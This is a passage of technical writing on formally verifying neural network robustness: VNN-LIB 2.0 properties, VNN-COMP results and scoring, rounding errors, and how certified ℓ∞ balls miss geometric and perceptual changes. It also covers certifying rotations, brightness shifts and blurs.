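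Version 2.0 also allows several networks, or several copies of one network, in the same query. A query can therefore test global robustness by looking for two inputs, anywhere in the input space, that are within ε of each other but get different answers. The file declares two copies of the network, with inputs A and C, and limits their difference at each pixel in both directions, using constraints such as `(<= (- A[0] C[0]) 0.1)`. The centre of the ball is now a variable too, so each constraint links two variables instead of bounding one.

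Previously, users had to merge the copies into one ONNX file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed. With the new version, they can declare one network equal to another, and the verifier can reuse its bounds.

### Constraints that are not boxes

The format can also describe sets other than boxes. The ℓ1 ball of radius 0.1 in the two-pixel example takes four assertions, the first of which is `(<= (+ X[0] X[1]) 1.1)`. For larger images, the compact encoding with one helper variable per pixel is hard to express, because every variable in a VNN-LIB file has to belong to a network. The ℓ2 ball is easier to write because it needs only one quadratic assertion, and version 2.0 allows variables to be multiplied.

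A verifier may still not be able to use such a file efficiently. The fast bounds in earlier sections rely on the formula w·x ± ε‖w‖₁, which works because each pixel has its own interval. A region with slanted sides needs a different calculation, or a larger box around it.

Output conditions have a similar problem. Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, note that most leading verifiers are optimised for a single "and" or a single "or" over linear comparisons. They need both, because they want to ignore mistakes that the network makes with low confidence. For a threshold of 80%, the output condition is that some wrong class's logit exceeds every other class's logit by at least 1.386. If the verifier answers `unsat`, no image in the ball is misclassified with more than 80% confidence. If it answers `sat`, the counterexample is misclassified,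 but with ten classes the network's confidence may be as low as 31%.

To avoid changing the verifier, Afzal and colleagues append a few ReLU layers that compute the whole condition and return one number, so the verifier only has to check that number's sign. This introduces a small approximation error, which they bound.

### VNN-COMP 2025

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on shared sets of ONNX and VNN-LIB files. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven verifiers and 25 benchmarks, 16 in the regular track and nine in an extended one. Each benchmark is a set of related problems whose time limits total at most six hours.

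A verifier gets 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and gets nothing if it runs out of time. Guessing therefore raises a verifier's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100.

The competition report describes 22 of the 25 benchmarks, and only three of those descriptions mention the ℓ∞ norm:

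- small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, at radius 1/255
- VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, with changes ranging from one pixel to all 150,528 input values
- traffic sign recognition, at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15

All three were in the extended track. Three benchmarks in the regular track (CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and CORA) also test image classifiers, very likely over ℓ∞ balls, though their descriptions don't give the norm.

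Boxes are much more common than ℓ∞ balls. For the MetaRoom benchmark, the proposers computed the lowest and highest value each pixel takes while a camera moves slightly, and used those as the box's limits. For safeNLP, the proposers represented a sentence and its paraphrases as points with 30 coordinates and took the smallest box that contains them. The sides of such boxes have different lengths, but the file has the same form as the one for a ball.

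The table gives the regular-track scores of the leading verifiers in 2025 and 2026. The maximum was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026, when the track had 24 benchmarks.

| Verifier | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |

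A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but the organisers have no comparable test for a proof. They accept an `unsat` answer unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. This favoured SobolBox, a 2025 entrant that samples inputs and answers `unsat` when it finds no violation, although sampling cannot prove that none exists. SobolBox received credit for 1,122 `unsat` answers, more than PyRAT, and the organisers counted only 55 of its answers as wrong.

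### The 2026 competition

The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 30 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 property file, and that four extended benchmarks were available only in that version. Most verifiers could read the new files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file used a construct they did not support.

Vibecheck took second place. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it over two months. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 regular problems, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. Kaulen entered a simple baseline that runs a PGD attack and then tries linear bounds without branching. It solved 1,551 problems, so nearly half of the regular track can be solved without a complete verifier.

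A new benchmark by Kaulen uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP, the certified training method described earlier that mixes attack loss and interval loss. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset | Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
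| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's. Because of timeouts, though, the wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the standard network's between 66.0% and 72.6%, so we don't know which is more robust. The benchmark contains ten problems from each network, including three on which α,β-CROWN had timed out.

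### Rounding errors and solver tolerances

The proofs in earlier sections treat pixels, weights and scores as real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In single precision, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Processors may add up a layer's inputs in different orders, so the same network file can give slightly different scores on different machines.

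The bounds of the ball must also be rounded. The number 8/255 has no finite decimal expansion, and the single-precision number closest to 0.6 is about 0.600000024, which is just outside the two-pixel ball.

Like the solver tolerances mentioned earlier, such errors matter only when the smallest margin is close to zero. In the two-pixel example, where the margin is 0.35 − 2ε, an error of 10⁻⁷ in the scores could change the answer only for radii within 5 × 10⁻⁸ of 0.175. But a competition with thousands of problems contains some close cases. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another, so they published a second set of results that accepted counterexamples missing the stated conditions by up to 10⁻⁶.

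Under this looser rule, 51 `unsat` answers from NNV, CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT changed from correct to wrong, and SobolBox's count of wrong answers rose from 55 to 437. The 51 answers were not necessarily false, because the tolerance allows counterexamples slightly outside the original input limits. At radius 0.1749995, the smallest margin in the two-pixel example is 0.000001, so the network is robust. If each pixel may exceed its limits by 10⁻⁶, the margin can fall to −0.000001. One verifier could then correctly prove robustness while another returns a counterexample that the rules accept.

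In 2026 the organisers began treating input and output errors separately. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the property file exactly, and a specified version of the ONNX software computes its output. If that output misses the condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to mark another verifier's `unsat` as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is also rounded, so the rule makes the results of borderline cases reproducible but doesn't establish whether the counterexamples are real.

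A more serious failure is a certificate that an attacker can exploit. Roy and colleagues cite Kai Jia and Martin Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), which uses rounding error to attack networks that a verifier has passed.

Solver tolerances are a separate source of error. A linear programming solver that accepts constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶ in effect searches a slightly larger set, which is more likely to produce a false counterexample than a false certificate. Rounding in the verifier's own calculations is the danger to certificates, because it can produce an invalid ReLU range like the one in the previous section.

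One remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. PyRAT's developers say its results remain valid despite rounding, but as of 2026 they claim this only for CPUs, not GPUs. A user can also add a safety margin by changing the last line of the two-pixel file to `(assert (<= Y[0] (+ Y[1] 0.0001)))`. An `unsat` answer then proves that `Y[0]` exceeds `Y[1]` by more than 0.0001 throughout the ball, which leaves room for small errors.

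Some benchmarks test for false proofs directly. In the 2025 version of SoundnessBench, every problem had a counterexample, so any `unsat` answer probably pointed to a bug. The proposers designed some of the problems to make the counterexample hard for PGD to find. In the longer term, the competition's organisers want verifiers to supply, with every `unsat` answer, a proof that a separate program could check.

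### Stored images

A certificate for the ball covers every stored image in it, but a counterexample may need pixel values between the 256 that an image file can store.

At radius 0.176, the two-pixel network is not robust, because the margin falls to −0.002 along the edge z₁ = 0.676. But an image file cannot store 0.676. The stored values within the limits run from 83/255 to 172/255, so the smallest margin is 0.35 − 89/255, or about 0.001. The network therefore classifies every stored image in the ball correctly, and continues to do so up to a radius of about 0.178.

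For this network the difference is small, and a user who wants a certificate at radius 0.176 could get one by checking only stored images. A mixed-integer program can do this by requiring each x'ᵢ to be a whole number divided by 255. The problem is already hard because of its integer variables, and this requirement adds one more for each colour value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

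## Harmful changes outside the ball and changed labels inside it

Even without rounding errors, a certificate covers only the set of images described in the property file, and the ℓ∞ ball can be the wrong set. It omits many changes that fool a network without altering what a person sees. At a large radius, it also contains images that people would assign to another class, so a certificate guarantees a wrong answer on them.

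### Eyeglass frames, rotations and shifts

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) began by attacking face recognition networks with directly edited photographs. When they altered the whole face, they fooled the network every time, with an average change of 1.7 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. But a person in front of a camera can't edit the photograph, and printing and scanning a pattern introduces an average error of 22.9, which would obscure so small a change.

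They therefore printed coloured patterns on eyeglass frames, at a cost of about $0.22 a pair. The frames cover about 6.5% of the image. They chose the colours by gradient descent, using many photographs of the wearer and moving the frames slightly at each step so that the pattern would still work if the glasses slipped. The search also penalised colours the printer could not reproduce and sharp contrasts a camera might miss.

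Three of the researchers tried the frames indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera. Two networks recognised all three in every photograph taken without the frames. With frames designed to hide the wearer's identity, the networks failed on at least 97% of photographs in five of six tests. In the sixth they failed on 80%, and only after the team enlarged the frames. Other frames, designed to make the wearer pass for a particular person chosen at random, succeeded in at least 87% of photographs in four of six tests and in about 16% in the other two.

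The frames leave most of the image unchanged, but a light frame over a dark eyebrow changes some colour values by most of their range. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to include that change would also include images that look nothing like the original.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) fooled networks by rotating images up to 30 degrees and shifting them up to three pixels in each direction, without adding any pattern. They tried 775 combinations per image, and the table shows how many images each network classified correctly under all of them.

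| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Shifts | Rotations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | PGD in the ℓ∞ ball | 98.7% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD in the ℓ∞ ball | 80.2% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten random moves | 91.3% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 69.2% |

Adversarial training in the ball made little difference on CIFAR-10 and made the MNIST network much more vulnerable to shifts. Training on rotated and shifted images worked far better (last row).

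Gradient attacks work well inside the ball but miss most of these failures. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps on the angle and shift left accuracy at 62.7%, while the worst of ten random choices of angle and shift reduced it to 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss has many local maxima as the angle and shift vary, so an attack that only follows the gradient easily gets stuck at a low one.

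Even a tiny shift can take an image with sharp edges outside the ball. Suppose four neighbouring pixels at the edge of a white stroke have values 0, 0, 1, 1. After a shift of one pixel to the right, they are 0, 0, 0, 1. The third value has changed by 1, so an ℓ∞ ball around the original image needs a radius of at least 1 to contain the shifted one, and a ball that large contains every valid image. If the shift is a fraction s of a pixel, the usual linear interpolation sets the third value to 1 − s, a change of s. A radius of 8/255 therefore allows a shift of at most about 0.03 pixels across a sharp edge.

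### Images in the ball that people label differently

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the opposite failure, where a change to the input alters the correct label but not the network's prediction. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks were robust at large radii.

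For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the radius. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same radius. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered digit counted as a successful attack if at least 70% of its labels were the same new class.

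At radius 0.3, 21% of the automatic attacks and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At radius 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. None of the unaltered digits changed class.

The team then tested a network by Zhang and colleagues with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the automatic attacks for that radius, the network returned the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's on only 63% of the images. On the handmade attacks, it matched people's on 12%, barely better than guessing. A program that always returned the original label would get the same scores, since people had changed their answer on 37% of the automatic attacks and 88% of the handmade ones.

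The network therefore behaved as its certificate guarantees. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but it shows only that the network gives every image in the ball the original digit's label. If that label is no longer correct for some of those images, the certificate guarantees that the network misclassifies them.

In the two-pixel example, suppose that people see the other class whenever the first pixel, z₁, is above 0.55. At radius 0.1, the margin is at least 0.15 throughout the square, so the network assigns the original class everywhere in it, including the quarter where z₁ is above 0.55. Better training or a better verifier can't help, because a network that was right in that quarter would fail the robustness test.

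Networks can learn such behaviour without losing clean accuracy because MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so few images in the dataset resemble the altered ones. MNIST also contains misleading shortcuts, such as the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In this dataset, that count is a fairly good sign of an 8 and hardly changes under noise of 0.4, though it should have little to do with which digit someone wrote.

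Smaller training radii reduce the problem but do not remove it. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with PGD at radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that those trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than ordinarily trained networks did, although the test images had changed by 0.3 or more. These comparisons use only the images on which people had changed their answer, so the samples are small.

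For natural photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite examples at radii larger than the usual 8/255. A change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain print, and one of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images. Even at 8/255, some of the attacked images in Bartoldson and colleagues' test no longer fitted their labels.

A better distance measure would have to place every image of x's class closer to x than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. Given such a measure and one labelled example of each class, we could classify any new image correctly by finding the nearest example. Defining a perfect perturbation set would therefore require the perfect classifier that robust training is meant to produce.

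### What a certificate means for security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of prediction, and the prediction may already be wrong. A classifier that gives the same answer for every input would be certified everywhere but useless.

An attacker can also create an image that receives a certificate for the wrong class. In the two-pixel example, suppose an attacker changes the first pixel of (0.5, 0.5) to 0.9. Both ReLUs are on throughout the ball of radius 0.1 around the new image, and the margin there is at most −0.25, so the deployed system would certify the wrong class. The change of 0.4 exceeds the radius, but the system cannot detect this because it does not have the original image.

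Attackers can also use certificates. If a system publishes the radius within which its answer cannot change, an attacker can start searching at the edge of that radius. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. More broadly, they worry about "security theater", in which an organisation drops other protections because it was promised a "guarantee", even though rotations and attacks measured in another norm remain possible.

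Defenders of the ball can reply that it is a necessary test, though not a sufficient one. Engstrom and colleagues criticise the field's reliance on norms such as ℓ∞, but they agree that two images look alike if they are close enough in one of these norms. Images that look alike can still be far apart in them. A network that changes its answer when no colour value has moved by more than 2/255 has a fault, whatever else it can withstand.

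The ball is also precisely defined. Under the broadest definition, an adversarial example is any input on which the network and a person disagree. Tramèr and colleagues note that this definition is difficult to work with because a person must judge every new image. A fixed ball avoids this problem and makes defences easier to compare. Cullen and colleagues themselves praise VNN-COMP as a model for comparing certification methods, though it leaves out randomized smoothing.

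Cullen and colleagues concede that the prediction cannot change if an attacker is limited to the certified norm and radius, and that partial protection still improves security. On the other side, Mądry and colleagues had left broader measures of similarity to later research.

The defence works better for some radii than for others. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, failing the test is clearly a fault. At 0.4 on MNIST, a network that people would consider correct everywhere must fail the test on many digits, so higher certified accuracy is not necessarily an improvement. The defence also doesn't account for the evidence that training in the ball can make other failures more common, as it did for shifted MNIST digits.

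### Unions of boxes

Some changes outside the ball have simple linear descriptions. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that a patch on an image is as easy to specify as an ℓ∞ change. For eyeglass frames in a fixed position, each colour value under the frames may range from 0 to 1, and every other value stays the same. This is a box with unequal sides, so the verifiers described earlier can take it as input. Proving anything about it would be much harder, because about 3,300 pixels of a 224 by 224 image can take any colour and many ReLUs would become unstable.

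Glasses can also sit in different positions, which requires several boxes. Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier accepts any union of polytopes, which are sets with flat sides that linear inequalities describe. Suppose we allow shifts of up to three whole pixels in each direction, followed by a change of at most ε per pixel. There are 7 × 7 = 49 shifted images, x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽⁴⁹⁾. With one 0/1 variable s for each, the constraints are

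s₁ + s₂ + … + s₄₉ = 1,
−ε ≤ x'ᵢ − (s₁x⁽¹⁾ᵢ + … + s₄₉x⁽⁴⁹⁾ᵢ) ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Exactly one s equals 1, so x' must lie in the ball around one of the shifted images. Verifying the 49 balls one at a time may be faster, since each gives narrow ranges for the ReLUs. Neither approach covers rotations or fractional shifts, which produce infinitely many images.

### Linear bounds on rotated images

When an image turns by an angle φ, each pixel of the result takes its value from a point that usually lies between four pixels of the original. As φ changes, the pixel's value follows a curve that no linear formula describes exactly. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepG, a system that encloses each of these curves between two straight lines.

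Balunović and colleagues illustrate the method with one pixel of an MNIST digit, for angles between 0 and π/4 (45 degrees). The lower line takes three steps:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a few angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A small linear program then finds the line that stays on or below these five points and is as close to them as possible on average, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
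2. Bound how far the curve could dip below this line between the sampled angles. A limit on how fast the gap can change makes this possible without checking every angle. The result is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
3. Lower the line by 0.10 to get 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid bound for every angle in the range.

The upper line works the same way. The solver then receives two inequalities per pixel and one extra variable:

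lower lineᵢ(φ) ≤ x'ᵢ ≤ upper lineᵢ(φ) for every i, with 0 ≤ φ ≤ π/4.

Setting all the slopes to zero turns this into an ordinary box, as Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified geometric robustness*. The slopes matter because all the pixels share one φ. If one pixel brightens and another darkens as the image turns, a box allows both to be bright at once, while the sloping lines largely rule this out.

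The lines fit better over a narrow range of angles, so verifiers divide the full range into pieces and check each one. Cohen and colleagues replaced DeepG's slow step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The table compares the two versions on 100 test images per dataset, and both certified the same share.

| Dataset | Change | Clean accuracy | Certified | DeepG, seconds per image | New version, seconds per image |
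|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 211 | 0.4 |
| MNIST | Shift up to 1 pixel in each direction | 99% | 98% | 461 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 | 7.6 |

Part of the speedup comes from hardware, because the original DeepG runs only on CPUs. Splitting the MNIST rotations into one-degree pieces gave the 98% in the table, while six-degree pieces gave only 86%.

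*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds each curve with several line segments, which follow it more closely. With six-degree pieces, this certifies 91% of the digits but takes 28 seconds per image, compared with about one second for Cohen and colleagues' method, so narrower pieces with simple lines are the better choice here.

### A brightness shift as a one-dimensional box

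For some changes no approximation is necessary. Suppose the lighting adds the same amount t to every pixel value, with t between −0.1 and 0.1. The altered image is

x'ᵢ = xᵢ + t for every i.

Since x is fixed, this is a linear layer with t as its only input. As with normalisation, we can merge it into the first layer. Where the network computed h = Wx' + b, the combined network computes

h = (We)t + (Wx + b),

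where e is the vector of ones, so We adds up the weights in each row.

In the two-pixel example, the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) add up to 0 and 2. On the image (0.5, 0.5), both hidden units start at zero, so

h₁ = 0, h₂ = 2t, and margin = 0.35 − ReLU(2t).

Interval bounds now give −0.2 ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.2 and an exact lower bound of 0.15 on the margin. Over the full square of radius 0.1, the lower bound was −0.05, so there was no certificate. The improvement comes from h₁, which is the difference between the pixels and cannot change when both brighten equally.

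The same calculation certifies every t from −0.5, which turns the image black, to 0.17. The black image is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 from the original, but the network is robust over the full ball only for radii below 0.175. A certificate for a structured change can therefore cover images far outside any ball over which the network is robust.

The property file needs only two input assertions:

```
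(assert (<= X_0 0.1))
(assert (>= X_0 -0.1))
```

For a CIFAR-10 photograph, these two lines replace 6,144. But the network file now includes the extra layer, so it is no longer the file the user will run. If some pixels would exceed 1, the extra layers must also clip them, which takes one ReLU per pixel, since min(1, v) = 1 − ReLU(1 − v).

The tool VeriS, introduced in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026), builds such layers for blurs, sound filters and similar changes. If x* is the fully blurred image, the new layer computes

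x' = x + z(x* − x), with z between 0 and 1.

At z = 0 the image is unchanged, at z = 1 it is fully blurred, and values in between blend the two. Encoding changes in timing, such as slowing part of a recording, also requires absolute values. VeriS writes each as |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), because verifiers handle ReLUs better. Without this and a second simplification, the verifiers solved none of the timing problems.

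In tests on images, speech and heart recordings, existing verifiers settled 4,289 of 5,508 problems with these layers. They did much better on blurs and filters (94%) than on timing changes (49%). For the blurs and filters, *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* also tried a plain box around the altered inputs, with these results:

| Encoding | Proved robust | Counterexample | Out of time |
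|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 0 | 3,546 | 18 |
| Extra layer with one input | 2,582 | 760 | 222 |

The plain box lets every value change independently, so its counterexamples were not real blurs or filtered recordings. The test also used a looser box than necessary, and a fairer comparison would have limited each value to the interval between its original and fully altered levels.

The guarantee with the extra layer covers only the blends between the original and one altered version. A blur at a different angle needs its own x* and a separate proof, or another input variable.
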